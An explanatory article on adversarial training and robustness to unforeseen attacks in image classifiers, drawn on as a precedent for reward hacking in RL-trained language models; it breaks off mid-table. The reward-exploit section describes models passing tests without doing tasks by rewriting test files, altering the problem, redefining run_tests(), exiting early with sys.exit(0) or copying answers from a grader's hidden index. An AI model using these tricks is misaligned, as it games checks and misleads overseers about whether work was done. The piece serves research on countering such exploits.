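# Robustness to unforeseen attacks as a precedent for reward exploits left out of training

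## The basic ideas of adversarial training and reward exploits

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, resistant to inputs altered to make it fail. While the model learns, the developer runs an attack against it and trains it on the altered inputs. Researchers have worked on the method for about a decade and have repeatedly found that a classifier trained against one kind of alteration often remains vulnerable to others.

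Reward hacking is a newer concern, about language models. A model that learns by trial and reward may find a way to score well without doing the task, for instance by overwriting the tests that grade its program. Developers train against the cases they know, much as computer-vision researchers did with altered images. How far the vision research can guide work on reward hacking depends on the mechanics of both problems.

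### Adversarial examples and limits on a change

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, to make the model get it wrong. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large image collection. They altered each value in a photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A person sees no difference, but the network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to a figure caption in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

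Such tiny changes matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who nudges every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of values. With 100,000 values, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the score moves by 7, though no single value has moved visibly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave in a nearly linear way, and that this explains most of their weakness to adversarial examples. Earlier guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity. In support they offered an attack that takes a single step:

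x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each input value raises the loss.

Saying that a model resists attack requires stating which changes the attacker may make. Researchers call that statement a threat model, and the most common threat models limit the size of the change, measured in one of three ways. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single value. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The L1 size is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs.

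Take a grey picture of 10,000 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and three possible changes to it:

| Change | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Ten pixels from black to white | 1 | 3.16 | 10 |
| Every pixel by 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

In a 10,000-pixel image, changing every pixel by 0.001 and turning ten black pixels white both produce a total change of 10. An L∞ limit of 0.01 and an L1 limit of 10 each allow some attacks that the other forbids. The L∞ limit caps the change to each pixel, so an attacker may shift the whole image by 0.01 but may not turn even one black pixel white. The L1 limit caps the total change, so an attacker may turn ten black pixels white but may not shift every pixel by 0.01, which would add up to 100.

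The limits that researchers use in practice are just as far apart. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) set the L∞ limit at 4/255 and the L1 limit at 2000/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images. Each image has 3,072 values, so an attacker who changes every value by the full L∞ limit makes a total change of about 48, roughly six times what the L1 limit permits. The L1 limit, about 7.8, lets an attacker move seven values from one end of the scale to the other.

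Tramèr and Boneh treat each kind of change as a set of allowed alterations, which need not be defined by a norm. For example, one of their sets contains rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels. Here, an attack family is a kind of change, and a threat model also specifies how large the change can be.

### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss low on the training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, changed the target to the loss after the attacker has done their worst:

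min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, S is the set of allowed changes, for example all those with an L∞ size of at most 8/255. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change δ in S that raises the loss most for a given image. E is the average over images and labels. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses parameters that keep the average worst-case loss low. If the loss is small for every δ in S, no allowed change can fool the model, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one. The formula does not include changes outside S, so it gives no guarantee about them.

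Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-10, they allowed each color channel value to move by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale and ran seven steps of size 2. For example, a red value of 100 in the original image could end anywhere from 92 to 108.

The attack begins at a random point within the limits, so this value might start at 105. The gradient then shows whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. If raising it would, the value goes up by 2, to 107. The same happens to all the other values at once. On the next step the gradient may point up again, which would give 109. That lies outside the allowed set, and the projection puts the value back at the nearest permitted point, 108. Later the direction may reverse, because the other values have changed too. In one line, with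 α for the step size and Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

After the seventh step, the training procedure updates the network's parameters on the altered image with its original label, as it would for an ordinary example. It then starts a new attack on the next images, using the updated network.

The step differs for other limits. Taking the sign of the gradient moves every value by the same amount, which suits L∞. For L2, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. For L1, the steepest step changes only the value with the largest gradient. Tramèr and Boneh found this too slow to be useful, so they built an attack that changes a chosen fraction of the values at each step.

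*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) estimates that adversarial fine-tuning takes about ten times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning when the attack takes ten steps. The one-step attack needs less computation, and Goodfellow and colleagues trained with it. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger perturbation limits, a network trained this way fits the narrow set of images that the one-step attack generates and has no resistance to PGD.

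PGD might have a similar blind spot, so they tested it by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attack ended in many different places, but the loss it reached was nearly the same every time. From this they conjectured that a network trained to withstand PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. The conjecture concerns different ways of searching one set S and does not carry over to a different set.

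### Robust accuracy and its price

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a given attack. Clean accuracy, also called standard accuracy, is the share it classifies correctly when the images are unaltered. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% against PGD with twenty, with the same limit on how much each attack could change an image. A robust accuracy figure is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy against a stronger attack within the same limit.

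Adversarial training also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images. A network of the same design trained without any attack reached 95.2%, about eight points more. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture. The average loss of clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 under an L2 limit to 17.5 points on the harder CIFAR-100 under an L∞ limit. About half of the pairings use a related architecture, not an identical one. With exact matches alone, the range is 4 to 14 points.

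Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave one explanation in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, using a toy problem with two labels. One feature of the input agrees with the label 95% of the time, and a small change cannot flip it. Many other features each agree with the label only very weakly, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on them. An attacker under a small L∞ limit can shift each weak feature enough that their average predicts the wrong label. They proved that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy here has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

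Real images may not behave like the toy problem, and adversarial training does not always lower accuracy on unaltered images. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised this accuracy when training data was scarce, most clearly on MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits.

### Reward exploits in language models

A language model generates text, and developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, an automatic grader scores each one, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For programming tasks, the grader is usually a set of tests. This works as long as the attempts that pass the tests are the ones that do the task.

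In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment in which the two can differ. The model must combine a few given numbers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, the answer is 3 × 5 + 7. The model works with two files. One holds the problem and a space for the answer, and the other holds the test.

A model can solve the task honestly by filling in the expression, or it can cheat by rewriting the test file so that it returns "True" for anything. It can also cheat by editing the problem file, for example by changing the target from 22 to 15 and submitting 3 + 5 + 7. Either method gives a proxy reward of 1, because the test passes. The true reward, which Khalifa and colleagues compute separately using the original numbers and never use in training, stays at 0. They define reward hacking as a proxy reward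 of 1 with a true reward of 0.

Other graders can be exploited in different ways. In the coding environment of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), the model can write its own version of run_tests(), the function that is supposed to check its work. An example in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) exploits the exit code, the number a program returns when it stops. The submitted function calls sys.exit(0), which ends the program with the code for success before any test has run.

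Exploits that work through the same weakness in the grading form an exploit type. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, sorts the exploits of tool-using models into six categories:

- reading answers from files that lie near the task but are not part of it
- tampering with the code or settings that do the measuring
- skipping required steps and forging their results
- satisfying a shallow check of the output format with empty content
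- writing answers that fit only the visible tests
- disrupting the grading, for example by crashing it

Whether an exploit counts as "unseen" depends partly on how finely one divides exploits into types. Thaman classes both rewriting a test file and redefining run_tests() as tampering, but someone else could fairly call them two types.

The definition of an exploit also affects the hack rate, the share of a model's attempts that use one. Thaman describes a run in which a model had to search a large log file for certain entries, found a hidden index that the grader kept for its own use, and copied the answers from it. Thaman counts this as an exploit, but under Khalifa and colleagues' definition it isn't one, because the answers were right.

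Developers have four main kinds of countermeasure:

- They can penalise detected exploits, by running a monitor over the model's attempts and giving a negative reward whenever it fires.
- They can discard the flagged attempts, so that the model learns nothing from them.
- They can change the training prompt, either to forbid exploits or, in a method known as inoculation prompting, to permit or even request them, in the hope that the model will not carry the habit into settings where nobody asked for it.
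- They can repair the grader, for instance by moving its private files out of the model's reach and protecting the scoring code from edits.

These countermeasures depend to different degrees on knowing the exploits in advance. The prompts in *Shallow Beliefs* list particular exploits with worked examples, and a developer can only close a hole in the grader after noticing it or guessing it might be there. Wong and colleagues' monitors are less specific. One is a second language model given a general description of reward hacking that doesn't mention the loophole in question. Even so, a developer has to build and check a monitor on a set of examples that is never complete.

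Researchers on adversarial robustness face the same problem with unforeseen attacks, which are attacks that a defence's designer did not know of or did not use in training. They have spent years measuring how well defences trained on some attack families work against others. The corresponding question for language models is how well a developer should expect a countermeasure trained on some exploit types to work on others.

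## Why training against one attack family leaves others open

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to rely on features that the training attack cannot change, and those features differ from attack to attack. For example, a small L∞ change can erase a faint pattern spread over every pixel but not a single bright dot. The reverse is true for an attacker who may alter only a few pixels. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), building on work by Ilyas and colleagues, calls a feature robust if it still correlates with the correct class under the worst permissible change. Which changes are permissible depends on the threat model, so the same feature can be robust under one threat model and useless under another. Training under one threat model therefore does not favor features for being robust under a different one.

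### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh made this precise with the toy problem that Tsipras and colleagues had used to explain the loss of clean accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the weak features x₁ to x_d comes from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1.

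The constant η is small and shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of weak features. With d = 10,000, η = 0.02 and p₀ = 0.95, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 when the label is +1 and −200 when it is −1, with a standard deviation of 100. The sum has the wrong sign only if it is more than two standard deviations from its mean, so a classifier that returns the sign of the sum is right about 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for one that returns the sign of x₀.

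Suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to 0.04. If the label is +1, the attacker lowers each weak feature by 0.04, which moves its mean from 0.02 to −0.02. The mean of the sum drops from 200 to −200, so the sum classifier's accuracy drops from 97.7% to 2.3%. The strong feature can fall only from 1 to 0.96, so its sign stays the same.

Suppose instead that the attacker has an L1 limit of 2. They can use all of it to change x₀ from 1 to −1, so the classifier that uses x₀ gets every input wrong. If they use it on the weak features, they lower a sum of about 200 to about 198.

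| Classifier | No attack | L∞ change of 0.04 | L1 change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

Each attack far exceeds the other's limit because the L∞ attack makes a total change of 400 and the L1 attack changes a single feature by 2.

Adversarial training on this problem would push a classifier towards one row of the table or the other, depending on the attack. Under the L∞ attack, the weak features nearly always point to the wrong label, so any weight on them raises the loss, and training reduces that weight until the classifier relies on x₀. Under the L1 attack, a large weight on x₀ raises the loss, so training cuts it until x₀ counts for about as much as any one weak feature. Neither procedure produces examples that would reveal the resulting weakness to the other attack.

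### Why no classifier resists both attacks

Keeping both classifiers and comparing their answers does not solve the problem, because the two attacks produce inputs with exactly the same distribution. Suppose x₀ is +1 and the weak features sum to about −200. Perhaps the label is +1 and an L∞ attacker has shifted the weak features, or perhaps the label is −1 and an L1 attacker has reversed x₀. No rule can determine from the input which attack happened.

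Tramèr and Boneh prove a limit on robustness to two attack families, using data where the same attacked input could come from an L∞ attack on one label or an L1 attack on the other. The two cases are equally likely, and any answer is right in one and wrong in the other, so a classifier's accuracies against the two attacks sum to exactly 100%. Allowing other attacks within the same limits can only lower the total. In this setup, with an L∞ limit of 2η and an L1 limit of 2, no classifier can therefore average more than 50% accuracy against the two families (Theorem 1). Always answering +1 also achieves 50%. Union robustness, where the attacker picks the worse family for each input, cannot exceed 50% either.

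The result extends to other pairs of norms. Reversing x₀ takes a change of size 2 in any Lp norm. Shifting all the weak features takes a change of 0.04 in L∞, 4 in L2 and 400 in L1. As the number of weak features grows, the L∞ figure shrinks towards zero, the L2 figure stays at 4, and the L1 figure grows. With enough weak features, x₀ is therefore harder to change under any Lp norm with p above 2, and the weak features are harder to change under any with p below 2. Tramèr and Boneh state the extension for pairs Lp and Lq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2.

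The impossibility result also depends on the size of the attacks. In an appendix, Tramèr and Boneh lower the L∞ limit from 2η to 1.5η, which is 0.03 here, raise the L1 limit to 3, and set p₀ at about 97.7%. A classifier can then do better than chance against both attacks. It multiplies the sum of the weak features by 0.02, which gives about 4 when the label is +1, and adds 3 or −3 according to the sign of x₀. Because it uses only the sign, changing x₀ by more than it takes to flip the sign gains the attacker nothing. An L∞ attacker can lower the weak part by 6, which leaves 4 − 6 + 3 = 1. An L1 attacker can turn the 3 into −3, which leaves 4 − 3 = 1, but then has little of its limit left for changing the weak features. The score stays positive on average in both cases, and the classifier is right on at least 65% of inputs even when the attacker chooses the family.

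### Rotations and translations

A small rotation or shift of a picture looks harmless to a person but can change many pixel values by a large amount, so the Lp limits do not describe it well. To include such changes in the toy problem, Tramèr and Boneh arranged the features in a grid, like pixels, and made x₀ slightly noisy. The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them has no effect. The only effect of a rotation or shift is therefore to move x₀ to one of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

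A classifier can resist shifts by ignoring all 49 positions where x₀ could land and summing the other weak features. With 10,000 features, this barely reduces accuracy, but a small L∞ change to those weak features defeats the classifier. A classifier that relies on x₀ withstands the L∞ change but can't locate x₀ after a shift.

By Theorem 2, the average error over these two families is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In the proof, the attacker swaps x₀ with a randomly chosen position among the N. One strong feature is hard to detect among many noisy weak ones, so the result is almost indistinguishable from an input with no strong feature. The same is true if x₀ initially points to the opposite label. By making the first swap and then undoing a swap of the second kind, the attacker can turn an input with the right strong feature into something very close to an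 input with the wrong one, without changing the distribution of the weak features. The L1 attack in Theorem 1 did the same, and the rest of the argument carries over.

In a numerical estimate for N = 49, one classifier has an error below 10% against L∞ noise and another has an error below 10% against the spatial attack, but no single classifier has an average error much below 42.5%. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) describes a similar tension in terms of weights. The classifier it analyses gives the same weight to every position that the strong feature could reach, so that feature's influence is diluted further as the number of positions grows.

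### What the toy problem can establish

These theorems apply to an artificial distribution, with attack sizes chosen to be just large enough to make an example of one label look like the other. Real photographs don't divide cleanly into one strong feature and thousands of weak ones, and nobody can measure η from them. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data and are not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesize only that current models learn superficial statistics of images, and that those statistics share some properties with the toy features.

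There is also reason to doubt that the impossibility holds for photographs, because people recognise a digit or a dog after any of these changes, so images contain information that survives all of them. The toy problem shows one way training can fail to find that information. Whether trained networks fail in this way is an empirical question, which researchers had begun to answer before the theorems existed.

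### The failure on MNIST, 2017 and 2018

In June 2017 Mądry and colleagues reported that their best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tested. These attacks had an L∞ limit of 0.3, meaning they could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach" and invited others to attack the network within that limit.

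In October, Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped the L∞ limit in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*. They altered digits to fool three undefended networks, using an attack that keeps the L1 and L2 sizes of a change small, then tested those digits on the defended network. One setting of the attack fooled it on 94.5% of 1,000 digits, with an average L1 change of about 34. PGD reached its highest success rate, 99.9%, only with an L∞ limit of 0.8, where its changes had an average L1 size of about 270 and left visible noise all over the picture.

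Sharma and Chen did not fix an L1 limit in advance, and their average L1 size of 34 is well above the limit of 10 that Tramèr and Boneh later used for the same digits. Sharma and Chen's experiment is therefore better evidence that L∞ size is a poor measure of visible damage than of how the network performs against L1 attacks of a given size. They also tried the most obvious repair, training with a larger L∞ limit. Training worked at 0.3 but failed at 0.4 and above, where the network scored around 11% even on unaltered digits, roughly what it would get by always naming the same digit.

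In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, posted in December 2017, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues tested networks against rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image. They tried 775 combinations on every image and counted it as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all of them. On MNIST, an ordinary network scored 26.0% and the L∞-trained network 1.2%, so L∞ training had made the network more vulnerable to these attacks. Almost all of the damage came from shifts. Against shifts alone, accuracy was 89.8% for the ordinary network and 34.1% for the L∞-trained one, while against rotations alone the two were about equal, at 71.0% and 72.0%.

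On CIFAR-10, L∞ training instead raised accuracy slightly, from 2.8% to 6.0%, but both networks were nearly defenceless. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that robustness to L∞ perturbations and robustness to rotations and shifts are largely independent. The networks could learn the second kind. When trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, their accuracy against the full search rose to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 97.3% on MNIST.

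Their work also weakened the case for treating PGD as a universal test. Gradients reliably lead to damaging L∞ changes, but a gradient-based search missed most of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's weakness to rotations and shifts. It left accuracy at 62.7%, while trying every combination of rotation and shift reduced it to 2.8%.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (May 2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues attacked the same L∞-trained network with a wide range of methods. Besides L∞ and L2 limits, they used an L0 limit, which caps the number of pixels the attacker may change but not the size of each change. For comparison, they tested an ordinary network and their own classifier, which learns a separate model of how each digit looks and picks the digit whose model best fits the image.

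| Classifier | L∞ limit 0.3 | L2 limit 1.5 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| L∞-trained network | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Schott and colleagues' classifier | 8% | 80% | 78% |

The L∞-trained network was easier to fool by changing a few pixels than an undefended network, with attacks needing a median of 4 pixels rather than 9. It was somewhat more robust than the undefended network to L2 changes, although Schott and colleagues wrote in their introduction that the changes needed to fool it were as small as for undefended networks. Their own classifier had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They did not train it on any attack, so an imbalance between attack families can arise without adversarial training.

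The L∞-trained network has been described as overfitted to the L∞ measure. Tramèr and Boneh thought this somewhat unfair, since the network does exactly what it was trained to do, and their theorems suggest that the imbalance in robustness may be unavoidable. I would not call either description wrong, because the network met its objective, but that objective covered much less than people hoped.

Tramèr and Boneh inspected the network's first layer and found a feature that is robust to only one attack family. Nearly all the filters in that layer had tiny weights, and the three with a large weight responded only when a pixel's value exceeded 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are fully black (0) or fully white (1). An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most and lower a white one to 0.7 at least, so neither crosses a threshold and the filters' output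 doesn't change. An L1 attacker, whose changes may total 10 across the image, can turn ten black pixels white. Each of those pixels crosses both thresholds, and the filters pass on the full change. The thresholds also hide weaknesses from gradient-based attacks, which complicates training on several families.

### The controlled measurements on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks of the same design against one attack family at a time and tested each on 1,000 images. The attack limits were 4/255 for L∞, 2000/255 for L1, and a 30-degree rotation and 3-pixel shift for the spatial attack.

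| Trained against | Unaltered images | L∞ | L1 | Union of L∞ and L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |

The L∞-trained network scores 71.0% against its own attack family, but only 16.4% when the attacker may also use L1 changes and 8.7% when the attacker may choose between L∞ changes and the spatial attack. An ordinary network scores 5.9% against the spatial attack alone, so L∞ training gave very little protection against that attack.

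Transfer in the other direction is much better. The L1-trained network keeps 53.4% accuracy against L∞ changes, which it was not trained on, and 53.1% against the union, so nearly every image that withstands the L∞ attack also withstands the L1 attack. Its clean accuracy is only about a point lower than that of the L∞-trained network. Training against L1 instead of L∞ loses 18 points against L∞ and gains 50 against L1. With 1,000 test images, the sampling error is about three points either way, far too small to explain these differences. By contrast, a network trained on the spatial family (rotations and shifts) scored 0.0% against L∞ changes.

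On CIFAR-10 at these attack sizes, the two kinds of robustness compete, but they don't rule each other out the way they do in the toy problem. The L1-trained network averages about 60% accuracy over the two Lp families, while guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

The asymmetry is not a general law about L1 and L∞, because on MNIST it disappears and even reverses. With limits of 0.3 for L∞, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2, Tramèr and Boneh measured these accuracies:

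| Trained against | L∞ | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| L∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

The L1-trained network has no resistance to L∞ changes. The L∞-trained network keeps some accuracy against L1 changes, but no more than an ordinary network. Attack sizes may be part of the reason. On CIFAR-10, the pixel changes in a full-strength L∞ attack sum to about six times the L1 limit. On MNIST, with 784 pixels and a limit of 0.3 per pixel, they sum to about 235, more than 23 times the L1 limit, so L1 training covers a much smaller part of what an L∞ attacker can do. This explanation is only a guess based on the sizes, and the two datasets differ in many other ways.

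On MNIST, training against L1 attacks transfers well to L2 attacks, and vice versa. A network trained only on L2 changes reaches 68.0% accuracy against L1 attacks, about ten points less than one trained on L1 itself. Unforeseen attacks therefore vary widely in difficulty, and the result for one pair of families doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

Robustness can fail to carry over even within a single attack family. When Tramèr and Boneh trained on CIFAR-10 with an L1 attack that always changed the same fraction of the values at each step, the network overfitted and did not become robust to L1 changes in general. They had to draw the fraction at random from 0.5% to 20% for each attack, and increase the number of steps from 10 to 20 to make the attack strong enough.

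## How robustness to unforeseen attacks is measured

Tramèr and Boneh's results vary with the pair of attack families and the dataset. Training against L1 attacks carried over well to L∞ changes on CIFAR-10 but not at all on MNIST. A general measure of robustness to unforeseen attacks requires deciding which attacks count as unforeseen and combining results from attacks that differ in kind and strength.

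### Two definitions of an unforeseen attack

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, call an attack unforeseen if the designer of the defence did not know of it and a person would still give the altered image its original label. In their example, advertisers alter pixels in new ads to get past ad blockers that learned only from the previous generation of ads.

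Outsiders can't easily check what a designer knew, and every attack becomes known once someone publishes it. Kang and colleagues therefore name certain attacks and ask developers not to train on them, so in practice "unforeseen" means "not used in training". L1 attacks count as unforeseen under this rule, although they were already in the literature. The definition also leaves unclear whether a larger version of an attack used in training counts as unforeseen. A designer who trains against L∞ changes of up to 8/255 knows that an attacker could use 12/255.

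Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, objected that earlier work had called attacks "unforeseen" without formally defining the term, sometimes when the test attack was no stronger than the training attack. Their definition compares the set of changes allowed in training, S, with the set allowed at test time, T. If S contains all of T, the adversary is foreseen, and a low loss in training guarantees a low loss at test time because the worst change in T is no worse than the worst change in S. If T contains all of S and more, for almost every image, the adversary is unforeseen. The loss on T is then at least as high as the loss on S, but the training result doesn't determine how much higher.

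By this definition, a limit of 12/255 is unforeseen for a model trained at 8/255. An L1 attack on an L∞-trained model is not, because neither set contains the other. To bring such attacks in, Dai and colleagues let the attacker choose between the new attack and the training attack, which amounts to union robustness with the training family always included. They measured it for a small network trained on CIFAR-10 against L∞ changes of up to 8/255:

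| What the attacker may use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (unaltered images) | 82.8% |
| L∞ changes up to 8/255, as in training | 47.5% |
| L∞ changes up to 12/255 | 28.1% |
| The training attack or L2 changes up to 1 | 24.9% |
| The training attack or small spatial warps | 4.4% |
| The training attack or recolouring | 47.5% |
| Any of these | 2.5% |

Recolouring adds nothing to the effect of the training attack, while warps destroy nearly all the robustness. At 12/255, a slightly larger version of the training attack, the network loses 19 of its 47 points, and a definition based only on kinds of attack would miss that loss. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes the same dependence on size. It trains one PGD model for each threat level, and each model does best near the level it was trained on.

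Dai and colleagues' definition also has drawbacks. It ignores whether anyone anticipated an attack, so an adversary at 12/255 counts as "unforeseen" even if the developer deliberately trained at 8/255 to protect clean accuracy. And because the union always includes the training attack, a model that resists a new attack but does badly on its training attack gets a low score, and the score doesn't show which attack was responsible.

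A third approach is based on when the defender learns of each attack, and it does not require one set to contain the other. Dai and others introduced it in a 2024 position paper, and *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) proposed a defence designed for it. For a grace period after the defender learns of an attack, the defence may have a fairly high loss against the worst of the known attacks, including the new one. When the period ends, a stricter limit applies. Undiscovered attacks are not counted, so the approach measures how quickly a developer can respond, not how well the original model would have resisted new attacks.

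Kang and colleagues' definition is the easier one to apply to reward exploits. A developer can keep an exploit type out of training, but would struggle to list every exploit that training covered, and without that full set nobody can check whether it contains another set.

### How the first ImageNet-UA scores a defence

Kang and colleagues built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA around their definition. Developers may train against L∞ and L2 attacks, the usual choices, and the benchmark reserves six others for testing:

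- L1 changes.
- Elastic, which warps the picture by moving its pixels along a smooth field of small displacements.
- JPEG, which alters the frequency values that a JPEG file stores instead of the pixels themselves.
- Fog and Snow, which draw weather over the picture.
- Gabor, which covers it with striped noise.

Random fog or snow does little harm to a classifier. Fog and snow attacks are harmful because the attacker uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the fog pattern, or the brightness and direction of the snowflakes.

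Each attack has its own unit of size. An L∞ size of 8 means 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, whereas a size of 8 in Elastic refers to displacement in pixels. To compare attacks fairly, Kang and colleagues used a common reference called adversarial training accuracy (ATA). For a given attack and size, ATA is the best accuracy achieved by any network in their set that was adversarially trained on that attack, possibly at a different size. The architecture is fixed, and for ImageNet images it is a ResNet-50.

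They then chose six sizes per attack. The range starts at the largest size that barely hurts a model trained on the attack, meaning accuracy within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary model gets on unaltered images. It ends where accuracy falls below 25% or where people can no longer recognise the pictures. Within that range they doubled the size repeatedly and kept the six sizes whose ATA values came closest to those of L∞. Some attacks fit the pattern better than others:

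| Attack | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 84.6% | 82.1% | 76.2% | 66.9% | 40.1% | 12.9% |
| JPEG | 85.0% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 72.8% | 34.8% | 1.1% |
| Fog | 85.8% | 83.8% | 79.0% | 68.4% | 67.9% | 64.7% |

The score for one attack, called UAR for Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness, compares the tested model with this reference:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

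Acc(A, εₖ) is the model's accuracy against attack A at the k-th size. Suppose a model scores 80%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% and 2% at the six sizes, a total of 242. The ATA values for Fog add up to 449.6, so dividing 242 by that sum and multiplying by 100 gives a UAR of 54. The ATA values for JPEG add up to 356.2, so the same accuracies against JPEG give a UAR of 68. Without the division, the two results would look identical, even though 2% against the strongest Fog attack is very poor, since a Fog-trained model gets 64.7%, and no JPEG-trained model reached 2% against the strongest JPEG attack.

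Dividing one total by the other also prevents a single small denominator from inflating the score. If the formula averaged six separate ratios, a model with 3.3% accuracy at the largest JPEG size would have a ratio of 300 there, which would add 50 points to its score. In Kang and colleagues' formula, the same 3.3% adds less than one point.

A UAR near 100 means that a model does about as well as models with prior knowledge of the attack. Even models trained against the attack score below 100, because the reference uses the best network at each attack size, while a single network is tested at all six sizes. The benchmark's overall score, the mean UAR, averages the UARs for the six reserved attacks.

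### Why one attack size misleads

When distortions are very small, every attack is nearly harmless and models rank by their clean accuracy, which favours undefended ones, while very large distortions make every model fail. Researchers who test at only one size can therefore reach very different conclusions depending on which size they choose. Kang and colleagues describe a network trained against strong L2 changes and then attacked with Elastic, which warps images. The network appears to resist small warps well, and only larger ones show that its L2 robustness hasn't transferred.

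OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a short account of the method, adds that testing too narrow a range of attack limits can reverse the conclusions of a comparison. It also explains why the range has to be chosen by testing well-defended models. An attack with a large limit uses all of it only when the model resists. Against an undefended network, the same attack succeeds early and leaves the image looking almost unchanged, so a researcher who judged the limit from that image would greatly underestimate it.

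### Stronger L∞ training and the held-out attacks

For the main experiment, Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. They trained each network against one of the eight attacks at one size, then tested it against all eight. The training attacks usually took ten steps, and the test attacks took 200. In both, the attacker tried to make the network classify the image as a wrong class picked at random.

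For L∞ training, the results were:

| L∞ training size | Clean accuracy | UAR on L∞ | UAR on L2 | Mean UAR, six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
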